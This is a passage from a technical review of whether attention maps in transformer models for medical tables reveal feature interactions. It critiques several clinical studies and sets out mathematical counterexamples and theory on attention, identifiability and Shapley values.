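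Dubbeldam and colleagues note that TabPFN and LimiX put several features into one token. If age and lactate share a token, the network can combine them before any attention step, and the map has no cell for that pair. TabPFN's second version may also add new columns computed from the data or remove existing ones, so the tokens may not match the columns of the original table.

TabICL's problem is that the attention weight between two columns depends partly on how far apart they are in the table. The model uses rotary position codes, which language models use to track word order. These codes rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Swapping two columns can therefore change the map, even though the patients are the same. To make predictions less dependent on column order, these models average over several arrangements of the columns, and each arrangement has its own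 map. For these reasons, Dubbeldam and colleagues left all three models out of their study.

In *TabPFN-Wide* (October 2025), Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues restored the match between tokens and features by switching off the steps that group, add and remove columns in the second version of TabPFN. They continued its training on artificial tables with up to 8,000 columns because they wanted a model for genetic and other molecular data, where a table may have a few hundred patients and tens of thousands of features.

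In this model, the outcome has its own token, which serves as the output token. Kolberg and colleagues score each feature by averaging the outcome token's attention weights on it over all samples, heads and layers. On artificial tables with known predictive features, the scores identified these features about as well as a random forest did. For real cancer data, they searched the medical literature for the ten highest-scoring genes. Nine of the ten for breast cancer had a published link to the disease, but only one of the ten for low-grade glioma, a brain tumour, did. Kolberg and colleagues suggest that researchers may have studied glioma less. The literature search tests only whether the scores are plausible, because the right features are known only for the artificial tables.

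With one token per feature, one could also read the feature-to-feature block of attention weights, but Kolberg and colleagues report scores only for single features. Scoring pairs would be hard in their glioma dataset, which has about 1.8 billion pairs from 60,664 features, and 247 patients.

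## What clinical studies have read from attention maps

Clinical studies rarely use rollout or gradients. Most average the raw attention weights, draw a heatmap and describe the most strongly linked features as ones the model uses together. This description needs evidence beyond the heatmap, and the studies differ in how much they provide.

### Early heatmaps for schizophrenia, melanoma and heart disease

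RobIn, a network for diagnosing schizophrenia by Organisciak and colleagues, has two kinds of attention. One gives each attribute a general importance, and the other, self-attention, is meant to show how attributes combine in a particular patient. The team ran twelve stress tests in which they added noise to the test data, erased values, or did both. These tests measured how accurately RobIn diagnosed patients from messier data, which a network could do well whatever its self-attention weights looked like.

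Christopoulos, Spanos and colleagues (2024), in *TRACE*, drew attention maps for two surveys. One covered melanoma in 415 people, and the other covered heart attacks and heart disease in 440,111 Americans. They write that the maps reveal "underlying relationships between pairs of features", but they name no pair. The findings they describe all concern single features, such as how often a person has skin checks. (People who have had melanoma probably get more skin checks because of it, so a high weight here may reflect a consequence of the disease.)

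The maps come from the network's final layer. The weights between features in this layer affect the prediction, unlike in an FT-Transformer, because TRACE averages all feature tokens before it predicts. If the network has more than one layer, though, the tokens entering the final layer already mix several columns.

### Two pairs from 303 heart patients

Rathod, Amrutkar and colleagues (2026) make the most specific claim about feature pairs in *A modular deep learning architecture for interpretable disease prediction*. They trained an FT-Transformer with two layers and two heads to predict coronary artery disease, using a public dataset of 303 patients from the Cleveland Clinic. Their heatmap shows strong attention between the columns "thal" and "oldpeak" and between "ca" and "exang". They conclude that the model "learns to jointly process these clinically correlated feature pairs".

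- **Oldpeak** is ST depression, a change in the electrocardiogram that appears during exercise when the heart muscle gets too little blood.
- **Exang** records whether exercise causes angina, which is chest pain from the same shortage.
- **Ca** is the number of major heart vessels, from 0 to 3, that show up on fluoroscopy, a moving X-ray.
- **Thal** has the categories normal, fixed defect and reversible defect in the original dataset. These are results of a thallium scan, which shows blood flow in the heart muscle. Rathod and colleagues call the column "thalassemia status", after an inherited blood disorder.

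All four columns are signs of the same disease, so they are likely to be correlated across patients. A model can use this dependence between features by adding a contribution from each, so the phrase "clinically correlated" is not evidence that the model processes them jointly.

The map is harder to interpret because Rathod and colleagues added and removed input columns and do not state which ones it covers. Before training, they expanded the 13 original features to 25 by adding four products (exang × oldpeak, chest pain type × maximum heart rate, age × maximum heart rate, and cholesterol × age), along with squares, ratios, risk categories and a composite risk score. A selection procedure based on random forests, run separately in each round of training, then dropped columns and could leave as few as five.

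The number of columns changes what counts as a strong weight. With 25 columns and an output token, evenly spread attention gives each token a weight of about 0.04, but with five columns the weight is about 0.17. Four of the 25 columns also contain oldpeak (ST depression): oldpeak itself, its square, its product with exang, and its ratio to maximum heart rate. Attention to ST depression can go to any of these, and the selection procedure may have kept only some of them.

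Third, a product column can carry an interaction without any attention between tokens. Suppose the model's log-odds contain the term 0.5 × (exang × oldpeak) and are otherwise additive. When exang changes from no to yes and oldpeak from 0 to 2, the mixed difference is

0.5 × (1 × 2) − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

The model then has a sizeable interaction between exang and oldpeak, but the map may show no link between them. Measuring interactions between the original features requires changing their values and recalculating all the derived columns.

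The results also give little sign that the network needed to combine columns. Rathod and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. On its own, the FT-Transformer had an AUC of 0.846, the lowest of their six deep learning models. Logistic regression, which only adds up its columns, had an AUC of 0.890 with the same preprocessing.

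The recommended model averages the FT-Transformer's prediction with that of an autoencoder-based classifier, a network that first compresses the patient's data. The combination had an AUC of 0.898. The heatmap describes only the FT-Transformer, so it doesn't show any interactions in the autoencoder-based classifier.

A direct check for an interaction between ca and exang would have been easy. Testing all four combinations of two values per feature for each of the 303 patients requires 1,212 predictions, which would take about a fifth of a second at the speed Rathod and colleagues report for the FT-Transformer.

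### Interactions inferred from accuracy

Kim and colleagues make a similar claim without using an attention map. They write that their network for sepsis patients "effectively captures complex feature interactions". They explain its predictions with SHAP, a method that uses Shapley values to divide each prediction among single features, and their analysis includes no pairs of features. The three most important features were the level of consciousness, mechanical ventilation and a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen.

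Their evidence for interactions is the network's accuracy, including its accuracy after they removed parts of the network. The network explained 15% of the variation in length of stay when it predicted from the output token alone, 22% from the feature tokens alone, and 29% from both. The feature tokens therefore contain useful information that the output token lacks, but the experiment does not show that this information is about interactions. Their multiple linear regression, which has no interaction terms, did at least as well as the feature tokens alone.

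### An Alzheimer's heatmap beside another model's explanation

Iqbal, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *FUSION-AD*, compared attention with a second kind of explanation. They trained several models to predict Alzheimer's disease from a table of 2,149 synthetic patient records. One was a TabTransformer, an earlier transformer for tables. Its heatmap showed the most attention on memory complaints and an assessment of daily functioning. Iqbal and colleagues say the map reveals hidden patterns and learned interactions.

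The paper shows SHAP values beside the heatmap and reports that the two agree, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between attention and SHAP and four of the top five features in common. It presents this agreement as evidence that the main predictors "are not artifacts of a single explanation method".

This is a fair argument for single predictors. But it cannot show that the heatmap represents interactions, because the SHAP values come from a different model, XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees. Two models can rank the same features highly because those features predict the disease well, even if one model adds their effects and the other uses interactions between them. The final FUSION-AD predictor averages the TabTransformer with an explainable boosting machine and does not include XGBoost.

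The comparison also concerns only single features. Ranking features by attention requires reducing the map to one number per feature, which discards the information about pairs. For example, one map could strongly link memory with daily functioning and mood with behaviour, while another links memory with mood and daily functioning with behaviour, equally strongly. Every feature receives the same total in both maps, so both would agree equally well with SHAP.

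SHAP values from the TabTransformer itself would have had the same limitation, because a model with an interaction and a model without one can produce the same SHAP values. For example, if a model outputs the product of two yes/no features, a patient who has both gets a SHAP value of 0.5 for each, measured against a patient who has neither. A model that adds 0.5 for each feature gives the same values.

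It is also unclear how Iqbal and colleagues produced the map. They report attention weights for numerical features, including body mass index and the score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking. But the original TabTransformer applies attention only to categorical columns and adds numerical ones later in the network. Iqbal and colleagues must have adapted the design, but they do not describe how.

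An explainable boosting machine predicts with a sum of curves for single features and separate terms for selected pairs, so its interactions are explicit. Iqbal and colleagues trained one with pair terms included, but compared only its ranking of single features with the transformer's attention. Comparing the pairs would have been a better test of whether attention reflects interactions, though agreement would still have been indirect evidence because the boosting machine is another model.

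### From attention weights to embeddings in cancer

A team at AstraZeneca developed the Clinical Transformer to predict the survival of cancer patients, and it has been tested far more than the other models. In *Pretrained transformers applied to clinical studies improve predictions of treatment efficacy*, Arango-Argoty, Kipkogei and colleagues (2025) used twelve datasets with 156,192 patient records. They used 134,626 of these records, all from one registry, only for pretraining, in which the network learns to fill in hidden features.

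Arango-Argoty and colleagues credit self-attention with finding interactions, but they derive their groups of related features from the output embeddings, which are the feature tokens as they leave the last layer, rather than from attention weights. They argue that attention weights give an incomplete picture because other parts of the network, such as the feed-forward layers, also process the information. For every pair of features, they compute the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

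Measuring the similarity between features avoids one problem with attention weights, but it doesn't measure interaction. According to the paper, high similarity suggests that two features are redundant. In a dataset of 1,479 patients who received immunotherapy, the group with the highest similarity, above 0.95, was cancer type, drug class and tumour stage. The paper suggests that this reflects how these features depend on each other in clinical practice. Its "feature interaction graph" is therefore closer to a map of shared information than of interactions.

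In a separate experiment that came closer to testing interactions, Arango-Argoty and colleagues artificially changed one or two features at a time and kept the others fixed. For each pair of features, they drew 50 combinations of values from the training data and recorded each patient's best survival score. The strongest pair was tumour mutation burden (the number of mutations in a tumour's DNA) and the neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio (a blood marker of inflammation), followed by mutation burden with haemoglobin and mutation burden with albumin, a blood protein.

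The two methods identified different pairs. Mutation burden and albumin had the lowest cosine similarity in the dataset, 0.09, but were among the top three pairs in the perturbation experiment. In general, pairs from different groups affected survival scores more than pairs within a group, so a search for interactions only within groups would have missed the pairs that affected the predictions most.

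Even so, the perturbation score is not a mixed difference. For each feature and each pair, the researchers tested whether the best scores differed from the original scores, then checked whether the pair's p-value was smaller than both single-feature p-values. An additive model can easily pass this test. If the best value of one feature raises the score by 1 and the best value of the other raises it by 2, changing both raises it by 3, which is a bigger effect than either feature has alone, even though the features don't interact.

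This may explain part of the ranking. Pairs of strong features tend to do well on such a test, and mutation burden, the neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio, albumin and haemoglobin were all among the six most important single features. The same procedure would have produced the four predictions needed for a mixed difference with almost no extra work.

### What the new cancer patients tested

Arango-Argoty and colleagues also tested results on patients the model had not seen, which the other studies did not do. In one dataset, they sorted genes into 50 groups by the similarity of their embeddings. Patients with a mutation in at least one of nine genes in one group did better on immunotherapy, with a hazard ratio of 0.58, meaning they died at 58% of the rate of other patients. In a separate cohort of 249 immunotherapy patients, the hazard ratio was 0.42 (p = 0.048).

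They then built a simple survival model from the ten groups most strongly linked to survival. In the separate cohort, the hazard ratio between the patients it rated as high and low risk was 0.53, compared with 0.76 for a model built from random groups. The embeddings had therefore identified genes that carry information about survival.

Neither result is about interactions between the genes. The researchers gave a patient the value 1 if any gene in the group was mutated, so they tested the group as a whole. A group can predict survival well if each gene has its own effect, or even if only one gene does.

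The claim that the nine genes matter specifically for immunotherapy does involve an interaction, between mutation and treatment. The evidence is that the hazard ratio was 0.86 in patients who had not received immunotherapy, compared with 0.42 in those who had. But the p-value for the 0.86 ratio (0.046) was about the same as in the immunotherapy cohort. Showing that the treatment makes a difference would require testing whether the two hazard ratios differ.

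For the third use of new patients, the researchers simulated higher activity of T-cell genes in melanoma patients who had not had immunotherapy, and looked at whose predicted survival improved. They derived eight gene signatures from the comparison and examined them in three immunotherapy cohorts. In the abstract, they write that they "validate this finding", but in the main text they report that the survival differences were not statistically significant, although for several signatures the differences were in the same direction in all three cohorts.

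The top pair, mutation burden and the neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio, was not tested this way. It could have been, because one of the twelve datasets is a lung cancer trial with both measurements for its patients. A standard survival regression with a product term for the two features would show whether they interact in predicting the outcome, if the trial has enough patients to detect an interaction.

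### Which checks the studies made

The table lists four kinds of check for the five studies published since 2024. "Accuracy only" means that the researchers changed the data or trained the model repeatedly but reported the effect on its predictions, not on any pair of features.

| Study | Pairs or groups reported | Known interactions | Interventions | Retraining | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
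| Christopoulos and colleagues | No named pair | No | Removed values, accuracy only | Five runs, accuracy only | No |
| Kim and colleagues | None | No | No | Four rounds, accuracy only | No |
| Arango-Argoty and colleagues | Pairs from perturbation, groups from embeddings | No | Yes, without a mixed difference | Ten splits, accuracy and single features | Gene groups and signatures, no pair |
| Iqbal and colleagues | Heatmap, described by single features | No | Noise and removed features, accuracy only | Ten splits, accuracy only | No |
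| Rathod and colleagues | Two pairs from attention | No | No | Five rounds, accuracy only | No |

As the retraining column shows, all five teams trained their models several times to see how much accuracy varied, but none used these runs to check their attention findings. Rathod and colleagues, for example, had five trained networks for heart disease and could have checked whether the link between ca and exang appeared in all of them. If it had appeared in only one, it would most likely have been due to chance.

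### Agreement with medical knowledge

Most of these studies rely on medical knowledge instead of such checks. Rathod and colleagues describe their pairs as clinically correlated, and Iqbal and colleagues call the agreement between their explanations "clinically plausible". Agreement with medical knowledge is weak evidence that a map shows the model's interactions, because it is easy to obtain, although it is reassuring when a model relies on features that doctors consider important.

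The heart dataset, for example, has 13 features, which were included because doctors already associate them with heart disease. These features form 78 pairs, and a cardiologist could probably find a reason to connect most of them. Rathod and colleagues had named four interactions in advance when they created the product columns. Neither of the two pairs they later read from the map was among those four, but both also seemed sensible. If the map had shown age and cholesterol instead, that would have looked like even better confirmation.

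The thal column is another example. Whether readers take its name to mean a blood disorder or a heart scan, they can think of a reason why it belongs with ST depression. The two reasons are unrelated, and neither depends on what the network computed.

Disagreement with medical knowledge doesn't show that an explanation misrepresents the model, either. Kim and colleagues found that high bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble, shortened the predicted stay in intensive care, whereas earlier research had linked it to longer stays. But the study had excluded patients who died, who may have included the sickest patients with liver failure. The model may well have learned this pattern from the patients who remained, in which case the explanation is faithful to the model even though a doctor might dismiss it as wrong.

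Agreement is more informative when researchers fix the expected pairs before looking at the map. Suppose cardiologists name ten of the 78 pairs in advance. A random ranking would place 1.3 of them in its top ten on average, so six would be clearly better than chance. Even then, the map might only reflect which features are correlated in patients, since doctors' expectations also come from patients.

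### Attention maps as a source of hypotheses

A more modest use of these maps is to suggest pairs of features worth testing. Because a separate test then checks each suggestion, the map does not have to be faithful, as long as it ranks true interactions higher than a random list would.

Suppose a table has 25 columns, and six of the 300 pairs of columns really interact. Twenty pairs picked at random would include 0.4 interacting pairs on average. If the top 20 pairs on the attention map include three, the map would be a poor explanation of the model, because the other 17 pairs are wrong, but it would still have raised the success rate from 2% to 15%.

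A shortlist also makes the statistical test easier to pass. The cancer dataset that produced the 50 gene groups has 469 genes, which form 109,746 pairs. To test all the pairs and keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, a researcher has to require a p-value of about 0.0000005 for each pair. For a shortlist of 20 pairs, 0.0025 is enough. Interactions are hard to detect with a few hundred patients, so the looser threshold can determine whether a study finds any.

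The lower threshold is justified only if the test uses different patients from those whose data produced the map. Otherwise, a chance pattern in the data can both shape the map and pass the test. Arango-Argoty and colleagues found their gene groups in one cohort and tested them in another, and a comparison with random groups showed that the selection had helped. The same procedure would work for feature pairs from an attention map.

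The right test depends on the hypothesis. The mixed difference determines whether the effect of exercise angina on the heart model's output depends on the number of visible vessels. Testing whether the two interact in patients requires a regression with a product term in a new cohort.

Researchers can also find candidate interactions in simpler ways than reading attention maps. With 25 columns, they can test all 300 pairs directly, and an explainable boosting machine selects pairs as part of its training. The case for attention is stronger in large tables, especially in genetics, where an exhaustive search takes a lot of computation. Strongly correlated pairs, such as an abnormal heart scan and ST depression, are poor candidates whichever method finds them, because few patients have one without the other.

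## What mathematics says about attention weights and interactions

Two networks small enough to check by hand show that feature interactions can't be reliably read from an attention heatmap. A model can place a strong weight between two features without combining them, and it can combine features without a strong weight between them.

### Two counterexamples

This example uses two yes/no features, raised lactate and age over 70, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the first network, the attention weights depend only on which column a token comes from, so they are the same for every patient. The lactate token has an attention weight of 0.9 on age and 0.1 on itself. If the value vectors are the features themselves, the attention step produces 0.1 × lactate + 0.9 × age. The residual connection adds lactate once more, and the network uses the sum, 1.1 × lactate + 0.9 × age, as its log-odds.

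In the second network, the output token gives each feature a weight of 0.5, which produces their average, h. The feed-forward layer then applies ReLU(2h − 1), the same unit that earlier produced an interaction without attention. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Raised lactate | Over 70 | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1.1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.9 | 0 |
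| Yes | Yes | 2.0 | 1 |
| **Mixed difference** | | **0** | **1** |

The first network has an attention weight of 0.9 but no interaction. A network with any number of features also has no interaction if the weights are the same for every patient and the values and the readout are linear, because the output is then a sum of terms that each contain a single feature. The second network has equal weights, but its output is positive only when both features are present.

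Replacing ReLU(2h − 1) in the second network with 2h makes the output lactate + age, which is additive. The attention map does not change, so no method that uses only the map can distinguish the two versions.

A feature with a tiny attention weight can also have a large interaction with another feature. If the weights are 0.99 on lactate and 0.01 on age, ReLU(100h − 99) is again 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. This requires large numbers in the feed-forward layer, which training usually discourages, but the second network, with its even weights, requires nothing unusual.

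Equal attention weights are compatible with interactions of any order. Suppose each feature is stored in its own entry of the value vector, such as lactate in the first and age in the second. The average then contains all the patient's feature values, scaled down, and the feed-forward layer can process them like an ordinary neural network. An FT-Transformer with 192 numbers per token has more than enough entries for sixteen features.

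The first example is slightly idealised. The normalisation steps in a real FT-Transformer divide each token by the spread of its own entries, which adds some interaction, but the effect is small if most of the token is the same for every patient. Both examples concern what a network can represent, so strong attention weights and interactions may still tend to occur together in trained networks, although the architecture does not guarantee it.

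### How softmax attention creates interactions

In a real transformer the weights change with the patient's values, and this creates interactions even without a feed-forward layer. Since the output token of an FT-Transformer starts without patient data, its query in the first layer is the same for everyone. Each feature's score s and value v then depend on that feature alone, and the output of one head is

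(e^s₀·v₀ + e^s₁·v₁ + … + e^sₙ·vₙ) / (e^s₀ + e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ),

where the terms with index 0 belong to the output token itself. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, use this form in their proofs. The numerator and the denominator are both additive in the features, but their ratio generally is not, because every feature's score appears in the denominator.

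For example, let lactate have a value of 1 if raised and 0 if normal, with e^s = 2 in both cases. Age and the ventilator always have a value of 0, so they add nothing to the numerator. Their e^s is 3 for patients over 70 or on a ventilator, and 1 otherwise. The output token has e^s = 1 and a value of 0. The effect of raised lactate on the output is then equal to its attention weight:

| Over 70 | On ventilator | Effect of raised lactate |
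|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Yes | No | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| No | Yes | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Yes | Yes | 2/9 = 0.22 |

Lactate matters less in older patients because age takes up some of the attention. The mixed difference of lactate and age is −0.11 without a ventilator and −0.06 with one. Because it changes with ventilator use, there is also a small three-way interaction. The weights between the lactate and age tokens don't affect either interaction, so the square of the attention map where a reader would look for the interaction is irrelevant. The interaction appears only as variation between patients in the output token's weight on lactate, and averaging the maps removes that variation.

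Feature tokens can also interact through multiplication. The score between lactate and age is the product of a query that depends on lactate and a key that depends on age, and the network multiplies the resulting weight by age's value vector. *Infinite-Dimensional Feature Interaction* (2024) counts these three factors and concludes that one attention layer can produce terms such as x₁x₂x₃. But when each token represents one column, the key and the value come from the same column, so without softmax the first layer multiplies only two different columns. Products of three different columns become possible in the second layer, because its tokens already mix features.

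### Can a transformer be additive?

Softmax creates interactions so easily that a transformer might seem unable to represent an additive model at all. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this claim for text. Suppose an additive model gives the word "good" a weight of 1. It should then score the text "good good good" two points higher than the text "good". But attention takes an average, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are, so the transformer gives both texts the same score. The argument holds for any number of layers.

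This is a theorem about representation, and it requires texts of different lengths, words that can repeat, and a network without information about word positions. A patient table meets none of these conditions, because it has a fixed set of columns, and each column occurs once and has its own kind of token. The first counterexample above is an additive transformer for such a table, so the theorem cannot extend to tables in general and does not prove that an FT-Transformer must have learned interactions.

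Leemann and colleagues also trained three kinds of transformer language model, this time with word positions, on generated texts. The texts used a vocabulary of ten words, and their log-odds were additive in the words. On texts that repeated the word "perfect", the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, whereas small feed-forward networks learned the additive rule well. Adding layers to the transformers did not help. But the experiment has the same limitation as the theorem, because repeating one word has no equivalent in a table.

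Their conclusion about explanations applies more widely, because many methods approximate the model near one input by an additive function (a surrogate model) with one score per feature. Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate called SLALOM, which gives each token two scores. The *value* is the token's effect on its own, and the *importance* determines how much weight it takes from the others. The lactate example fits this form exactly. Age has a value of zero and an importance that is higher in patients over 70, which no single score can describe. When the researchers removed up to ten words from real texts, SLALOM predicted the model's new output with up to 70% less error than the next best method. However, it does not score pairs, so it does not list interactions.

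### Why one layer can handle pairs

The best theoretical support for reading attention as interaction comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*. They study linear self-attention, which leaves out the softmax. The target is a function in which every token i receives a sum of pairwise effects,

yᵢ = Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · w(xⱼ),

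where f is the strength of the effect of xⱼ on xᵢ and w is the form it takes. One of their examples is a simplified genetic model in which some gene variants activate others.

They prove that a single layer can represent every such function exactly if and only if each token has at least as many numbers as there are different inputs. In a table, a natural choice is to count each combination of a column and a value as one input. Sixteen yes/no columns then need tokens of 32 numbers. Numerical columns must first be divided into ranges. A linear network that connects every input to every output needs more parameters than the attention layer, by a factor that grows with the square of the number of columns.

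In the simplest construction, the score between two tokens equals f, so the attention scores are a table of pairwise effects. Even here, there are two reasons not to read them as interactions. First, if f is 0.9 for all combinations of lactate and age, and w does not depend on lactate, the mixed difference is zero. Second, Ustaomeroglu and Qu show that different parameters can compute the same function. For instance, doubling every score and halving every w does not change the output.

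A table allows another change. Suppose w is always 1. We can add 0.5 to the score between lactate and age, whatever the patient's age, and subtract 0.5 from the score between lactate and the ventilator, whether it is on or off. The sum stays the same for every patient because each has exactly one age and one ventilator status. The link with age now looks stronger and the link with the ventilator weaker, but all predictions and mixed differences are unchanged.

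Ustaomeroglu and Qu also prove that an idealised form of training finds the correct pairwise function if the data contain no noise, the function is of the form above, and each input occurs alongside sufficiently varied others. The last condition suits sequences in which any element can occur any number of times. With the encoding above, it fails in every patient table, because no patient has both raised and normal lactate. Their guarantee about learning therefore does not cover such tables, although the result about representation does.

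### Why triples are harder

*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) compares two search tasks on a list of N whole numbers. In Match2, the network must decide for each number whether adding one number from the list gives a multiple of M. In Match3, it must decide whether adding two numbers from the list does. With M = 10 and the list 3, 7, 1, 5, 4, for example, 3 and 7 form a pair, and 1, 5 and 4 form a triple.

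A single head with only three-dimensional queries and keys can solve Match2 for a list of any length. The construction places each number on a circle, so that the dot product of query and key is proportional to cos(2π(xᵢ + xⱼ)/M), which is largest exactly when the two numbers match. Multiplying the scores by a large constant makes softmax give almost all the weight to matching numbers and to one blank token, which takes the weight when there is no match. In this network, a strong weight between two numbers identifies a matched pair.

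Match3 is different because attention compares the query with one key at a time, so no score depends on two other numbers jointly. Sanford and colleagues turn this into a proof by dividing the list between two people, Alice and Bob. The first number in the list is 0, so it belongs to a triple if one of Alice's numbers and one of Bob's add up to a multiple of M.

To compute the layer's output for the first number, Alice and Bob only need to exchange their parts of the numerator and denominator for each head. But a known result shows that they must exchange about as many bits as there are numbers in the list. A layer with H heads, each with m numbers at p bits of precision, therefore cannot solve Match3 when m × p × H is below a constant times N/log log N, for sufficiently large N. This holds however powerful the feed-forward layers are.

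This is a limit on representation, and it hardly affects small tables. The default FT-Transformer has eight heads with 24 numbers each, so m × p × H is 6,144 with 32-bit numbers, while a table with sixteen features has only 17 tokens. The limit could matter for a genetic table with 60,000 columns, but the theorem does not specify the constant.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove a similar limit for numbers of unlimited precision, but they have to restrict the size of the feed-forward layer, which Sanford and colleagues leave unlimited.

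Neither theorem rules out three-way interactions in a single layer. If the output token takes an even average, h, of three yes/no features, then ReLU(3h − 2) is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. Here the three columns are known in advance, whereas in Match3 any three positions might match, depending on their values. Medical tabular data usually presents the easier problem, because a feature such as lactate is always in the same column. The theorems therefore do not show that attention "only handles pairs", and they do not justify reading an attention map as a complete list of interactions.

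### What depth and higher-order attention change

A second layer can build on pairs that the first has formed. Sanford and colleagues show that two layers with a single small head each can solve the restricted version of Match3 used in their proof. Two layers are also enough if two of the three numbers must be neighbours, because the first layer can add neighbours together and the second can search for a match. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that even many layers cannot solve the unrestricted task unless the network's size grows with the list. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) finds that depth also helps when searching a graph of N points, where one layer needs a size that grows with N² and two layers need only about N log N.

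Attention maps are also harder to interpret when a model has more than one layer. If a token already combines information about lactate and age after the first layer, a second-layer weight on it may be part of a three-way interaction, but the map shows a link between only two columns.

Higher-order attention directly scores groups of more than two tokens. In the third-order version, the network computes a weight for each token and every pair of tokens, so N tokens produce about N³ weights instead of N². A single third-order head, with queries and keys of five numbers, can solve Match3. With sixteen features and an output token, it would have 4,913 weights instead of 289, which is easily manageable. With 60,664 features, it would have more than 200 trillion. Kozachinskiy and colleagues reduce the computing time with Strassen attention, which calculates the score of a triple from three pairwise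 products. *Poly-attention* (2026) describes a general family that includes standard, third-order and Strassen attention.

In *Beyond Pairwise Attention*, Amiraslani and Gao (2026) tested what such layers learn, using networks without feed-forward layers. On lists of six and eight numbers, one layer of standard attention learned Match2 almost perfectly but stayed below 90% accuracy on Match3 at every width they tried. A layer that combined pairwise and third-order attention reached 99.3% and 92.5%. However, one layer of standard attention learned a fixed three-way interaction perfectly. The task was to determine whether the number of ones in three given positions was odd, and any one or two of those positions alone give no information about the answer. Accuracy fell sharply with four or five positions.

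*Higher-order epistasis*, a joint effect of three or more gene variants, poses the same problem in genetics. *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (2026) reports that, on simulated data, every standard or higher-order attention model of a matched size failed when the effect involved four or more variants, while an ordinary feed-forward network succeeded at every order. Together with the results of Amiraslani and Gao, this suggests that attention learns high-order interactions poorly when the network is small and has no strong feed-forward layer. Both studies used artificial tasks, so they are weak evidence about full-sized clinical models.

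The weights of third-order attention are somewhat closer to interactions, because this design multiplies the value vectors of the two tokens and then adds the products. Even with constant weights, age and the ventilator interact if both of their value vectors change with the patient. The size of the interaction still depends on how much those vectors change, which the weight alone does not show.

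### Large weights on small vectors

The same problem affects standard attention. A layer multiplies value vectors by their weights and adds them up, so a weight alone does not determine how much a vector contributes. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.4. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore measure the length of the weighted vector after applying the matrix that combines the heads. Their method starts from this weighted sum, which is an exact identity for any transformer.

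How much vector length matters depends on the trained model. In the language model BERT, the token that separates two passages received very large weights but contributed little, because its vectors were short where its weights were large (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero. In a translation model, matching words with their translations was also more accurate using vector lengths than using weights.

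In a table, the length of a contribution is still not enough to show an interaction. The token for lactate is a constant vector plus a part that depends on the patient's result. If the value vector consists mostly of the constant part, lactate can make a large contribution that is the same for every patient. A large contribution that varies between patients can still be purely additive, as in the first counterexample.

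### Different weights with the same output

Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. The weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 produce an average of 1, and so do the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If the middle token is age, its weight can be 0.8 or 0.2 without any effect on the rest of the network.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the number of tokens exceeds the length of a head's value vectors by more than one, infinitely many sets of weights produce the same output for a given input, even if all weights must be positive and add up to 1. The weights then cannot be uniquely recovered from the output. In the default FT-Transformer, whose value vectors have 24 numbers per head, tables with 25 or more features meet this condition. With 100 features, the weights can change in at least 76 independent directions without affecting the output. A table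 of 16 features does not meet the condition, but its weights can still be ambiguous if the value vectors are linearly dependent.

The theorem assumes that each patient's weights can change freely. In a trained network, they are computed from queries and keys, using the same matrices for every patient. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts alternative weights only if the head could compute them. Some of the theorem's alternatives may fail this stricter test.

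Brunner and colleagues propose *effective attention*, which removes the part of the weights that doesn't affect the head's output. In BERT, which has 64 numbers per head, effective and raw attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer. Effective weights can be negative, which makes them hard to read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a variant whose weights are positive and sum to 1. Both methods make the weights unique, which is useful for wide genetic tables, but unique weights don't prove that features interact, because an additive model can have them too.

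### Attention weights and Shapley values

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) ask whether attention can at least divide credit fairly among features. Shapley values divide a total payoff among players according to what each one adds, averaged over all orders in which they could join. They prove that raw attention weights are not Shapley values for any payoff, unless all tokens receive equal attention.

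Suppose the total attention each token receives were its Shapley value. Shapley values must add up to the total payoff, so the payoff would have to be the total amount of attention. The attention weights from each token sum to 1, so adding a token always raises the total by 1, and each Shapley value must be 1. But in the three-feature attention matrix used earlier to illustrate rollout, lactate receives 0.6 in total, the ventilator 1.3 and age 1.1. A similar argument shows that rollout doesn't give Shapley values either.

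Attention flow, which treats weights as the capacities of pipes, produces Shapley values if all the players are tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow. This payoff is a property of the attention map, not of the model's prediction. It is also additive, because Ethayarajh and Jurafsky calculate the flow once for the whole network, so removing a token always removes the same amount, whichever other tokens are present. No two features can therefore interact in this game, even if they interact strongly in the model.

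## Experiments on data with known interactions

Testing whether trained networks tend to give large weights to interacting pairs of features requires knowing which pairs really interact, and nobody knows this for a real patient table. Researchers therefore simulate data. They choose a formula, use it to generate the outcome, train a network on the simulated data, and compare the interactions they read from the network with those in the formula.

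If the map doesn't show a planted interaction, either the network hasn't learned it or the network uses it without any sign of it on the map. Accuracy on new data helps to distinguish these cases, provided that nothing else in the table predicts the outcome.

### Relevant features and interacting pairs

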